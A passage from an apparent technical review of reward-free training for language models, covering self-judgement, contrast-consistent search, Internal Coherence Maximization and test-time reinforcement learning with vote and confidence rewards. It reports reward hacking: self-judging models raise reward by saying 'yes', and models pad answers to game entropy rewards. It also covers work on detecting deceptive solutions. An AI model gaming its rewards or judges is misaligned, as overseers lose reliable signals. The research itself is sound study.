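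Because the same weights produce the response and the verdict, an update that makes the model more likely to answer "yes" raises the reward without improving any response. The model is also likely to overrate the kinds of response it most readily produces. Its verdicts were of little use for training even at the start. When the original model served as a separate judge, the trained model scored 73.8% after 200 steps, the same as before training. With OpenAI's larger GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, the score rose to 82.4%.

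Dash and colleagues stabilised self-judgement by training the judge on labelled examples and penalising suspicious "yes" verdicts, among other changes. The best version reached 77.0% after 100 steps, a modest gain that depended on outside labels.

A fixed judge can't become more lenient during training, but the writer can still learn to produce wrong answers that the judge accepts. In Rentschler and Roberts' experiments, a frozen copy of the model worked about as well as a judge that changed during training. Accuracy eventually declined with two of the frozen judges from other developers.

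The Countdown experiment may have avoided both problems because its judge was given only the numbers, the target and the proposed expression, without the reasoning that produced it. A persuasive explanation could not influence the verdict, and each check was a short calculation. In the meta-evaluation experiments, the judge read the whole solution, including any claims that it was correct. Hiding the reasoning from the judge is therefore a promising safeguard for tasks where the final answer can be checked by itself. However, no experiment has isolated its effect, and the studies also differed in their tasks, models and length of training.

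## Labels chosen for coherence with one another

Coherence methods label many questions together, searching for a set of labels that do not contradict one another and that each help the model predict the others. They differ from self-judgement, which assesses one answer at a time, and from majority voting, which compares many answers to the same question.

### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) presented an early version of this approach in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They wanted to recover what a model represents as true even when it writes something false, so they used its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads a text.

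Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns each question into a pair of statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" statements from each of them, and does the same for the "No" statements, so that the last word alone does not separate the two groups. It then trains a probe, a small classifier that converts activations into a probability that the statement is true. The loss for each question, which training minimises, is

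[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min(p(yes), p(no))².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. With that term alone, the probe could output 0.5 for everything, so the second term penalises uncertainty. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a total loss of 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

Across five models and ten datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on the correct labels. The CCS loss treats true and false symmetrically, so training does not establish which side of the probe means "true". Burns and colleagues reported the accuracy of whichever assignment scored higher, which uses a little information from the correct labels.

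### Why consistency does not single out knowledge

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy these conditions perfectly. Burns and colleagues had expected few features other than truth to do so. For example, a probe has zero loss if it gives p(yes) = 1 and p(no) = 0 when the question has an even number of letters, and the reverse when the number is odd. The proof shows only that such probes exist. Which one training finds depends on what is prominent in the activations.

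Their experiments show that CCS can learn the wrong property. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. CCS's accuracy on whether a review was positive fell to chance, and many of its probes perfectly distinguished prompts ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed". In another test, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice and said that everyone agrees with her and copies her answers, which made her opinion unusually prominent. The probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In a subtler version, the prompt's examples showed Alice answering wrongly whenever a text was about a company. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave the wrong answers for companies while doing well on other topics.

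Farquhar and colleagues also found that CCS usually agreed with principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the paired activations differ most. Principal component analysis does not use the consistency condition, so CCS probably works more because of the paired statements than because of its loss.

### Internal Coherence Maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, added a stronger requirement in a method called Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM). Labels must not only avoid contradictions but also be mutually predictable, meaning that the model can infer each label from all the others. For a set D of questions xi with labels yi, the score is

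U(D) = α × [sum over i of log P(yi | xi, all other labelled examples)] − number of contradictions,

where α sets the balance between the two parts. To calculate each probability, the method puts the other labelled examples in the model's prompt and reads off the probability of the label in question.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims: lying is more harmless than honesty, honesty is more harmless than lying, cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and writing correct code is more harmless than cheating. Exactly one claim in each pair can be true, which leaves four possible labellings. Two of them apply opposite standards to the two pairs, for instance by rating both honesty and cheating as more harmless, and so score lower on mutual predictability. Of the other two, one follows the ordinary meaning of "harmless" and the other reverses it,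 and the model assigns the ordinary meaning a higher probability. Unlike CCS, ICM can determine which side means "true", because the model's predictions depend on the wording of the claim and the label.

The consistency check is still necessary, because labelling every claim "true" would also make the labels easy to predict. Without it, the search almost always ended up giving every claim the same label on a task that compared pairs of responses, but rarely did so on trivia questions.

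With 1,000 yes-or-no questions there are 2^1000 possible labellings, so ICM uses a search modelled on simulated annealing, a technique that accepts some bad changes early on and fewer later:

1. Give eight examples random labels and remove any contradictions.
2. Pick an example, labelled or unlabelled, with a preference for unlabelled ones that have a logical connection to labelled ones.
3. Give it the label that the model finds most probable in view of all the others.
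4. If this contradicts an existing label, try every consistent way of labelling the two examples and keep the one with the highest score.
5. Keep the change if the total score rises. If the score falls by d, keep it with probability exp(−d/T), where T is a temperature that gradually decreases.

At the initial temperature of 10, the search accepts a change that lowers the score by 5 about 61% of the time. After 7,000 steps the temperature is about 1, and the search accepts such a change less than 1% of the time. Resolving contradictions before scoring lets a new correct label overturn an old wrong one. Final accuracy fell only moderately when all the initial labels were wrong, so the search can also recover from a bad start.

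Finally, Wen and colleagues fine-tune the model on the labels, so that it can label new questions directly. They use models that have only been pretrained, so earlier human feedback cannot explain the results. People still write the task description and the rules for what counts as a contradiction.

### Comparison with human and true labels

The main experiments used Llama 3.1 models with 8 or 70 billion parameters. In the first three tasks, the models had to judge solutions to GSM8K arithmetic problems, recognise common misconceptions in TruthfulQA, and choose the more helpful and harmless of two responses in Alpaca. Each of these tasks had about 2,000 to 2,600 unlabelled training examples. A fourth task was to tell which of two blog posts a man had written. The figures are percentages of correct labels on test questions.

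| Task | CCS | Labels from GPT-4o | ICM | Labels from people or the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 67.0 | 75.1 | 77.0 | 78.1 (true labels) |
| TruthfulQA | 63.0 | 81.9 | 90.9 | 92.0 (true labels) |
| Alpaca | 53.0 | 65.2 | 68.0 | 65.5 (one person per example) |
| Blog author's gender | not tested | 77.0 | 79.7 | 80.5 (true labels) |

The blog task, which involves guessing a blogger's gender, is the best evidence about questions beyond human ability. Human annotators got only about 60% right, but the bloggers had reported their own gender, so researchers could check the answers. Training on ICM's labels nearly matched training on the true labels, while training on the annotators' labels gave worse results.

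The TruthfulQA result is less secure. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues report in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* that the consistency rule for this dataset used the true labels to determine which answers had to share a label. If the model easily recognises one answer as false, the rule can then determine the labels of other answers to the same question. The search therefore uses some information from the true labels, so the score is not strictly reward-free.

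Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train an assistant from Claude 4 Sonnet's pretrained model. Long prompts made the original search impractical, so they divided 5,000 pairs of responses into groups, fine-tuned a model on the labels of all but one group, and used it to relabel the group left out. They trained a reward model on the final labels and used it to guide reinforcement learning. On average, the assistant matched one trained with production-quality human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code. These scores come from another reward model, built for Claude 4 Opus, so they are only indirect evidence of what users would prefer.

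The trained reward model itself did less well, beating one trained on 512 human labels but, on average, falling short of one trained on 5,000. On two difficult test sets, most of the reward models scored close to chance, while the one trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%.

### Simpler methods and failed replications

Much of ICM's gain may be possible without its search. Shrivastava and colleagues showed the model a few examples with random labels, which convey the format of the task but nothing about the right answers. They report that this alone recovered 53% to 93% of the gap between the untrained model's accuracy and its accuracy with many correctly labelled examples. They recovered 83% to 100% with a simple combination of bootstrapping, which feeds the model's predictions back as examples for the next round, and removing contradictions.

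Wen and colleagues regard mutual predictability as the main reason for ICM's success. The simpler methods do not calculate it, though bootstrapping may improve it indirectly. The random-label result also suggests that much of the original gap came from the model's unfamiliarity with the task or its format. Shrivastava and colleagues found that a stray space at the end of ICM's prompts made Llama predict a number, and removing the space slightly raised the untrained model's accuracy.

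ICM's published code and settings did not reproduce its reported results in a replication attempt. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples. Knowing when to stop at the peak would have required true labels. The search also needs a lot of computation, which grows with the square of the number of examples because each new label requires recalculating the predictability of the existing ones.

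With about 30,000 training examples instead of 2,000, true labels improved GSM8K and Alpaca accuracy by about ten points, while the simpler unsupervised methods gained less, gained nothing or collapsed. Shrivastava and colleagues did not run ICM with that many examples. They suggest that a model learns something new from large training sets, which it cannot do from labels drawn from its existing knowledge.

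The case for choosing labels by coherence depends on three premises: the model represents the concept the user wants, the concept is salient enough for the search to find, and no other concept produces equally coherent labels.

### Does the model represent the concept?

Language models represent many concepts internally. Probes trained on correct labels can usually separate true statements from false ones using a model's activations, sometimes even when the model is playing a character who says false things. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), a probe trained on examples whose instructions conflicted with the truth stayed above 0.9 AUROC across three models. This is strong evidence that the activations contain the information, but finding it required labelled examples.

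The premise fails for questions that the model cannot answer or that have no objective answer. Ideally the method would then be unsure. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested this by mixing GSM8K solutions with political opinions. The methods tested included CCS and bootstrapping, which was used as a substitute for ICM because it needs less compute. The paper measured how much of the spread in the scores came from the arithmetic questions. A figure of 50% would mean equal confidence on both kinds of question, and no unsupervised method reached 60%. The summary, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), reports that bootstrapping ended up labelling every politically liberal answer correct.

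### Is the concept salient?

Wen and colleagues built a task that ICM should fail. In each pair of poems, the preferred one mentioned the sun, but the model was told only to choose the better poem. ICM did no better than guessing. The preference is coherent and the model can recognise the word "sun", but nothing in the task connects mentioning the sun with a poem's quality, so a search over the model's existing ideas of quality could not find this personal preference.

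A more troubling failure occurs when the prompt names the right concept and the search still finds another. In one of Canavan and colleagues' tests, models had to classify politicians' statements as factually correct or incorrect. The labels from nearly every method, including bootstrapping, matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. In another test, the prompt included a professor's preference for one of two arithmetic solutions, chosen at random. This lowered most methods' accuracy by over ten points, while changes to punctuation or verb tense usually lowered it by less than five. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), an earlier attempt to remove such distractions, did not help appreciably in the professor test.

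Salience also depends on the mix of examples. Many safety tasks involve rare events, so Canavan and colleagues trained the methods on command-line sessions that were 99% or 100% harmless, then tested whether the methods could recognise malicious sessions. No method that learned from these sessions exceeded 0.75 AUROC. A probe trained on labelled comparisons of numbers, a much easier, unrelated task, reached 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter model but 0.67 with the smaller one.

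These experiments do not measure salience independently. Researchers infer that political leaning was more salient than accuracy because the search found it. This inference explains the failure afterwards but does not help predict future failures.

### Is there an equally coherent rival?

Farquhar and colleagues expect that more elaborate consistency conditions will not solve this problem. Representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict text from the internet. Each set of beliefs can be about as consistent as the model's own knowledge, so labels that follow one of them would also be mutually predictable.

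*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) gives the best reply. It defines coherence as the log of the joint probability of all the answers, where the model predicts each answer from the ones before it. ICM's score is similar, but the model predicts each label from all the others. Maximising coherence is thus a form of sharpening applied to a whole set of answers instead of one output, and it amounts to finding the answers that the model can describe in the fewest bits. On this account, the supervision comes from pretraining, and a false but internally consistent theory should score poorly because it conflicts with much of what the model has read.

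One experiment suggests that coherence can help distinguish honest solutions from deceptive ones. GPT-5 wrote both honest and deliberately wrong but convincing solutions to groups of related mathematics problems. A model with only 0.6 billion parameters gave higher probabilities to the deceptive solutions when it judged each solution separately, but the honest solutions made one another more predictable than the deceptive ones did. This method may expose lies written on request more easily than mistakes that a model makes consistently.

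The reply is weakest for errors that are common in the training data, because pretraining makes them coherent too. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that pretraining may not determine a unique best set of beliefs. Their search also continued past its best results on GSM8K. A small Llama model started at 24.9% accuracy and averaged 45.9% in the best round of each run, but only 35.6% in the final round. Moral judgement is harder still, because competing ethical frameworks can each be coherent. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) applies ICM to moral judgement because true labels are hard to construct.

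Labelled examples can separate the rivals if the rivals disagree on them. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) shows that a probe trained only on a model that follows its instructions cannot distinguish the true answer from the prescribed one, even if the activations contain both. The successful probe in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* learned from cases where the two conflicted. Canavan and colleagues tried an easier remedy, combining the CCS loss with true labels for easy questions, and also tried pooling many probes. Both methods sometimes helped, but neither worked reliably across their tests.

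## Training on self-generated rewards and how errors feed themselves

Agreement and confidence can also serve as rewards for training. The updated model then computes the rewards for the next round, so its earlier errors affect what it learns. If most of its samples share a wrong answer, training makes that answer more common, and it wins the next vote by a larger margin.

### Test-time reinforcement learning step by step

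Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, introduced test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which repeats these steps:

1. The model writes 64 responses to a question.
2. A program extracts the final answers and finds the most common one. This becomes the pseudo-label, an answer that training treats as correct although nobody has checked it.
3. Each response with that answer gets a reward of 1, and every other response gets 0.
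4. GRPO compares each response's reward with the average for the same question. It makes responses above the average more likely and those below it less likely. To save computation, this step uses only 32 of the 64 responses.
5. The updated model continues with other questions and takes a new vote whenever a question comes round again.

They trained separately on each benchmark, going through MATH-500 ten times and the 30 questions of AIME 2024 eighty times. The table gives the percentage accuracy of a single response before and after training.

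| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking mode off | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

The gains in mathematics are large, and in a run on MATH-500 they came close to those from training on the true answers to the same questions. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one benchmark also improved its accuracy on the others. The gains on GPQA's science questions are much smaller, and the model that gained most in mathematics got slightly worse there.

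Some of the improvement probably comes from learning to finish an answer within the token limit. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved only 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems, compared with 32.5% of those at the second-highest difficulty. Something other than mathematical ability, such as reaching the token limit, probably lowered its score on the easiest problems. Its responses to them averaged 2,339 tokens, close to the limit of 3,072. After training on these problems, its responses averaged 624 tokens and its accuracy was 71.2%.

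Zuo and colleagues stress that the trained model can outperform the vote that supervised it. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, He and colleagues report 50.8% for a vote among 1,024 samples before training and 68.1% for a single response afterwards. For the 1.5-billion-parameter version, the figures are 37.3% and 48.9%. He and colleagues give the benchmark as AIME 2024, but both scores after training match Zuo and colleagues' results for AMC.

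### Confidence rewards

Other methods replace the vote with a measure of the model's confidence. For a response y of T tokens, let pt be the model's distribution over the next token at position t. He and colleagues list these rewards among others:

- **Self-certainty:** (1/T) × sum over t of KL(U ‖ pt), where U gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability.
- **Token entropy:** −(1/T) × sum over t of H(pt), where H(pt) = −sum over tokens v of pt(v) log pt(v).
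- **Average log-probability:** (1/T) × log p(y | x).
- **Sequence probability:** p(y | x).

Self-certainty and token entropy depend on the whole distribution at each position. If a vocabulary had only two tokens, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the self-certainty would be 0.51 and the entropy 0.33. With equal probabilities, the self-certainty would be 0 and the entropy 0.69. Both measures therefore reward a concentrated distribution, even if the model samples the unlikely token. The other two rewards depend only on the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote.

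Confidence rewards don't require comparing final answers, so they can apply to essays as well as arithmetic problems. Each score can be computed from one response, although training still compares several.

### The arithmetic of feedback

Let p be the share of responses that give the majority answer. With a reward of 1 for that answer and 0 for the rest, the formula for the KL-regularised optimum gives a new share of

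p′ = p × exp(1/β) / (p × exp(1/β) + 1 − p).

Dividing p′ by 1 − p′ gives a simpler form:

p′ / (1 − p′) = exp(1/β) × p / (1 − p).

Each fully optimised step thus multiplies the odds of the majority answer by exp(1/β). With β = 1, a majority of 40% grows to 64% after one step, 83% after two and 93% after three. The majority answer gains this share whether or not it is right. If the correct answer starts in second place with 35%, its share falls to 21%, 10% and then 4% over the same three steps.

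The growth compounds because each step starts from the latest model and penalises only the distance from it. If every step penalised distance from the original model instead, the best share would stay at 64% as long as the majority answer stayed the same. A fixed reference and a substantial penalty could limit the feedback, but they would also limit the gain when the majority is right.

In practice, the penalty is often left out. He et al. omitted it from their default runs, and adding one with β = 0.005 delayed collapse by only about 40 steps. They suggest that the reward and the penalty pulled the model back and forth. A simpler explanation is that the penalty hardly restrains the model at this β, since the optimum given by the formula multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^200.

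Zuo and colleagues explain why training can still work when many votes are wrong. At the start of a run on AIME 2024, only 37% of the pseudo-labels were correct, but 92% of the individual rewards were. The model's answers were so scattered that the most common one, which serves as the pseudo-label, made up only 16.6% of them. Even when the pseudo-label was wrong, most wrong responses differed from it and correctly received a reward of 0, which Zuo and colleagues call a "lucky hit".

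The 92% is only limited reassurance, because most rewards can be correct even when they favour a wrong answer. Suppose that 10 of 64 responses give the wrong majority answer, 4 give the correct answer, and 50 give various other wrong answers. Then 50 of the 64 rewards are correct, or 78%. But every reward of 1 goes to a wrong response, and the correct answer gets 0, just like the other wrong answers. An ideal update makes the majority answer more common and reduces all the others by the same proportion, including the correct one. The 50 correct zeros don't prevent this, though the update may still teach the model something useful elsewhere, such as how to finish a solution.

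### A convergence theorem and its assumptions

He and colleagues prove that TTRL ends with the model always giving the answer that won the first vote, assuming that the majority answer never changes and its share increases at every step. The share of all other answers then shrinks geometrically toward zero, at a rate they give as exp(−1/β) per step. Responses that reach the winning answer keep their relative probabilities, so the final model is the original model restricted to one answer per question.

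A steady increase in an answer's share does not guarantee that the share approaches 100%. It could rise from 40% to 45%, then to 47.5%, and continue with ever smaller gains without passing 50%. The proof in the appendix makes a stronger assumption, that every update covers at least a fixed fraction η of the distance to the fully optimised step, and this does force the share towards 100%. One inequality in the proof is reversed, but the starting share gives the bound needed to fix it, because the other answers shrink most slowly at the beginning.

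The stated rate requires still more. Near the end, an update that covers a fraction η of the distance multiplies the share of the other answers by about

1 − η × (1 − exp(−1/β)).

This equals exp(−1/β) only when η = 1, that is, when every update reaches its optimum. With β = 1, each such update would remove 63% of the remaining share, while an update that covered a tenth of the distance to the optimum would remove only about 6%. The theorem is therefore a good guide to where training leads on a question with a stable majority, but not to how long it takes.

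An experiment by He and colleagues on four single problems fits the predicted direction. They drew 1,024 responses at every step to reduce the effect of chance on the majority vote. The majority answer to each problem stayed the same throughout. Its share of the responses started at 7% to 15%, grew at each of the first ten steps and reached 98.5% to 99.8% after 50 steps.

The theorem treats each question separately, although all questions share the model's weights. Taken literally, it predicts that after training, a single response will be as accurate as the first vote. Wang and colleagues, who separated sampling error from population-majority bias, found roughly this with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. On MATH-500, the trained model solved about 90% of the questions that its first votes had solved, plus some others. But the theorem cannot explain accuracy well above the first vote, or a fall to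 almost zero. Both happen only if the winning answers change, usually because training on some questions affects others.

He and colleagues sketch a similar argument for some of the confidence rewards. It assumes that a more probable response always earns a higher reward, which is true of sequence probability but not of average log-probability. For example, a response of two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 each has a total probability of 25%. A response of 100 tokens with probabilities of 0.98 each has a total probability of 13%, but its average log-probability is much higher. The evidence that these rewards also end in collapse is therefore mainly experimental.

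### Early gains and later collapse

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems, and tested it on three competition benchmarks. At first, training on majority-vote rewards matched or beat training on the true answers. Later, the vote-based reward kept rising while accuracy fell, a pattern known as collapse.

They then varied the sampling temperature, the number of responses per question, the KL penalty and the number of updates per batch. Making a separate update for each of the 64 questions in a batch caused collapse within 20 steps. The later updates in each batch used rewards from a model that had already changed. The model collapsed within 180 steps with 32 responses per question and within 220 steps with 16, while runs with 8 or fewer lasted a full pass through the data. Even the most stable combination of settings collapsed after around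 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes.

They conclude that collapse is inevitable and only its timing varies, but their results don't establish this. Self-certainty remained stable with every number of responses they tried, although it barely improved the model. When a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 was trained with majority voting, more than 80% of its rewards stayed correct throughout the run. Both might have collapsed with longer training.

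How a model fails depends on the reward. With majority voting or self-certainty as the reward, accuracy declined gradually. With sequence probability, responses became very short, as they did when Talwar and colleagues trained a base model on its log-probability.

Rewarding low token entropy or high average log-probability led to repetition instead. Suppose a solution has 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.8, so its average log-probability is −0.22. Adding 300 repeated tokens with probabilities of 0.99 each raises the average to −0.06 without improving the solution. Dividing by length thus prevents the reward from favouring short answers, but encourages the model to pad them with predictable text.

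Under majority voting, a model could earn the full reward every time by giving the same answer to every question, because the reward depends only on whether its answers agree. This could explain why a model starts failing questions it used to answer correctly, since a habit that increases agreement can spread to all of them.

Repeated voting can damage a model, but so can training hard enough on one batch of unreliable rewards. In one extreme test, He and colleagues took a single vote on 1,024 questions and then made 1,024 updates with those fixed rewards. Agreement reached 100%, and accuracy on all three competition benchmarks fell to zero.

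### Training on a single question

To see whether training corrects mistakes, He and colleagues trained the model on 25 randomly chosen MATH500 problems, one at a time. They trained on each problem for 100 rounds, with average log-probability as the reward, and checked the model's greedy answer after each round.

Only two of the 25 answers went from wrong to right, and one went from right to wrong. In the other 22 cases, the model became more confident in its original answer. The direction of change depended largely on which of the model's eight sampled responses earned the highest reward. If that response was usually correct, training could correct a wrong greedy answer.

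Training on one problem also affected others. A further test used six problems for which the highest-reward response was usually wrong. Training on each of these changed the model's answers to two other problems from wrong to right. However, these were the same two problems that the model had learned to answer correctly when trained on them directly. It already favoured good solutions to them and may have needed only a small change to get them right, so randomly chosen test problems would have provided stronger evidence.

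### Small question sets

Whether training collapsed depended on the number of training problems. He and colleagues took samples of 32 to 16,384 problems from DAPO-17k and trained on each sample for 600 updates, with 32 problems per update. Runs with 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while those with 512 or more collapsed. When they repeated the smaller sizes with three random seeds, the runs with 32 problems never collapsed and those with 512 always did.

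The smaller sets also changed the model less. After 600 updates on 32 problems, the trained model's KL divergence from the base model was 0.057, about half the figure for 512 problems. He et al. suggest that a small set teaches the model isolated answers, whereas a large set changes its general behaviour.

GRPO may also help because it compares responses to the same question. Once they all agree and get the same reward, the question stops contributing to the updates. With only 32 problems, the model reached agreement quickly and had little left to learn. A large set keeps supplying questions on which the responses disagree, and each one changes the weights further.

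This is encouraging for test-time training, where the set of questions is naturally small. When He and colleagues trained a model on 40 AMC problems, it improved on AMC and AIME 2024 without collapsing. With the same batch size on all of DAPO-17k, performance rose and then fell as usual. However, the boundary between 128 and 512 comes from one model and one dataset, so it is not a general safety limit.

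They also trained on 32 problems chosen because the majority answer was wrong. On each problem, the most common wrong answer appeared in more than 40% of 64 samples from the base model. During the first steps, one or two votes still matched the true answer. After 100 steps none did, and the model had become more consistent in its mistakes. Yet its accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC improved.

The improvement cannot have come from learning correct answers to the training problems. The model may have learned something more general, such as a useful format or a stronger tendency to use its usual methods. Random rewards can also improve some models (discussed in a later section). So better scores on other benchmarks do not show that TTRL's pseudo-labels were right.

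### Correct answers lost during training

A rising average can hide questions on which the model gets worse. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, followed individual questions through TTRL. They found that the model reliably answered 44.5% of the questions correctly from the start, and training mostly reinforced those answers. The model got worse on another 21.6%, and only 0.7% counted as newly learned.

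Those figures suggest about 31 losses for every gain, but the definitions exaggerate the imbalance. A question counts as degraded if at least half the responses were right at first and this share then fell by more than 20 percentage points. It counts as learned only if the share rose from below 15% to at least 50%. A question whose share rose from 30% to 90% meets neither condition, so Lin and colleagues classify it as having no significant change.

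The share of MATH-500 questions that degraded also varied greatly between models, from 53.8% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to 13.8% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 0.8% for Qwen3-4B. The Llama figure is hard to reconcile with the model's overall score, which rose from 43.9% to 52.1%, because the group sizes and the average loss among degraded questions imply a final accuracy of at most about 45%. Different checkpoints or sampling settings might explain the gap. The Qwen2.5 result is safer evidence that training can destroy correct answers while the average improves.

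Lin and colleagues describe an early period, which they call the extinction window, when correct and wrong answers still compete. Once a wrong answer dominates the votes, the model seldom samples the correct one, and the few correct samples receive no reward. They propose the flip rate as a warning sign. This is the share of questions on which the majority answer changes from one step to the next. It rises while answers compete and falls as they settle, before accuracy visibly drops.

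The flip rate falls when the model settles on either correct or wrong answers, so a drop can show that an answer is becoming fixed but not whether it is wrong.

Wang and colleagues give the clearest example of a model's answers agreeing with each other without being correct. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the 30 questions of AIME 2025, where nearly all of the model's pseudo-labels were wrong. The average share of sampled answers that matched the majority answer approached 100%, while accuracy fell to zero.

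The model started at only 0.8% accuracy, so it had little to lose. The run is also compatible with He and colleagues' experiment on wrong majorities. In both cases, the model became consistently wrong on the questions it trained on. He and colleagues found the improvement on other benchmarks, whereas this result concerns the training questions.

Wang and colleagues found much larger losses on 1,351 mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. TTRL lowered the same model's score from 39.5% to 10.9%, but raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's from 72.4% to 76.1%. They reported results from the final checkpoint of every run because a user without labelled answers would not know when to stop training.

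The comparison covered five models and six benchmarks. TTRL, which rewards agreement among sampled answers, collapsed before the end of training in 3 of the 30 combinations, while RENT, which rewards low entropy, collapsed in 11. Agreement therefore seems to be a more robust training reward than confidence, although neither reliably prevents collapse.

Most of this evidence comes from open models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and the largest model in these studies has 32 billion. The effect of size is unclear, since Zuo and colleagues generally found larger gains with larger models, while He and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B-Base collapsed sooner than the 1.7-billion-parameter version. The best systems of late 2026 would start with correct majority answers to more of these benchmark questions, but they could still face the same problem on questions difficult enough to challenge them.

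### What the remedies can fix

The simplest remedy for chance errors in the vote is to take more samples. Wang and colleagues found that training on AMC became steadier as the number of responses rose from 16 to 64, but on DAPO-17k, He and colleagues found that more responses hastened collapse.

The two results may differ because responses are used both to vote on the pseudo-label and to train the model. Using more responses in the vote makes the pseudo-label more reliable, but training on more of them can also push the model more strongly towards that label. Wang and colleagues used only eight training pairs per question, however many responses they used in the vote. Their question set was also much smaller.

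Wang and colleagues' own method, PC-Dr.DPO, weights updates by the reliability of the vote. It trains on pairs of responses, one with the majority answer and one without. When the majority is small, it concentrates on pairs that the model already ranks in the desired order, which makes the update more cautious. They report that the method matched or beat the best competing method in 24 of the 30 combinations, though two of those were ties in which every method collapsed.

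Reliability weighting cannot correct a wrong answer that a large majority of responses share, because that answer still receives the full update. PC-Dr.DPO also stores the responses to a question once they all agree, and trains on them again if a later vote reaches a different answer. This protected earlier solutions and raised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's final score on MATH-500 from 56.3% to 58.4%, but it can also preserve an error if the stored responses all agreed on a wrong answer.

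Other methods keep more of the information in the votes. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that majority voting reduces the spread of answers to a single label. A bare majority and a unanimous vote produce the same pseudo-label. EMPO, one of the methods in He and colleagues' survey, sets each response's reward to the share of samples with the same meaning.

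Such a reward slows the feedback. In the earlier example, a wrong answer has 40% of the responses and the correct one has 35%. With β = 1, one fully optimised step under majority voting changes these shares to 64% and 21%. If each answer's reward is instead its own share, and the remaining answers are widely scattered, the shares become about 44% and 37%. The correct answer takes longer to disappear, but the wrong answer's lead still grows.

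*What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a majority answer as a positive label only under strict conditions. It also uses negative labels to rule out some answers, so the model can learn from a question without treating any one answer as correct. The strict conditions keep the method from rewarding weak majorities, but they do little to stop it from rewarding a wrong answer that the model strongly favours.

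A different approach preserves minority answers. A 2025 method by Zhou and colleagues selects answers by majority vote and rewards novelty to keep them varied. This variety gives a correct answer more time to become common, but unusual answers can also be wrong.

Lin and colleagues' method, TTRL-Guard, is also designed to preserve minority answers. It reduces the reward while the majority answer keeps changing, and gives a small reward to any other answer with at least a quarter of the votes. Once the votes on a disputed question have settled on one answer, the method often skips that question to avoid reinforcing a possible mistake.

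Compared with TTRL, this method raised the average score from 42.3% to 45.5% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 57.6% to 59.7% for Qwen3-4B. On MATH-500, the share of degraded questions for the Qwen2.5 model fell from 13.8% to 3.8%. Lin and colleagues expect the method to work best when a model starts with accuracy of about 30% to 70%. It does not protect a correct answer that gets less than a quarter of the votes, but it does protect a popular runner-up that is wrong. They also warn that the settings may need tuning for each dataset, which would normally require labelled answers.

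Correcting a wrong majority requires information that the original vote lacks. Co-Reward, another method in He and colleagues' survey, takes a second vote on a rephrased question and rewards agreement with both results. This can expose an error caused by the wording, but a misconception will usually lead to the same error in both votes. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, Co-Reward beat TTRL in only 2 of the 30 combinations.

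Liao and colleagues use tool checks to correct popular wrong answers before training rewards them. Of these remedies, this one has the best chance of overturning a confident mistake, because the result of a calculation doesn't depend on how many samples agree with it. However, if the tool's result determines which answer counts as right, the search uses an external verifier and is no longer reward-free. The tool can also confirm the majority's error if the model misunderstands the problem and writes a program for the wrong calculation.

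## Whether reward-free search can find anything new

A tool check can overturn a wrong majority because it brings in information from outside the model. According to a common sceptical argument, a search without such help cannot find anything new:

1. The search uses only the model and the prompt.
2. Processing cannot add information about the right answer.
3. The search can therefore only bring out what the model already had.

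Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, put this formally for a model that writes its own training questions and answers. Let X be the ability the model should acquire and Pt its weights after t rounds. In each round the model generates data, and training on those data produces the new weights Pt+1. If neither step uses outside information about X, then

I(Pt+1; X) ≤ I(Pt; X),

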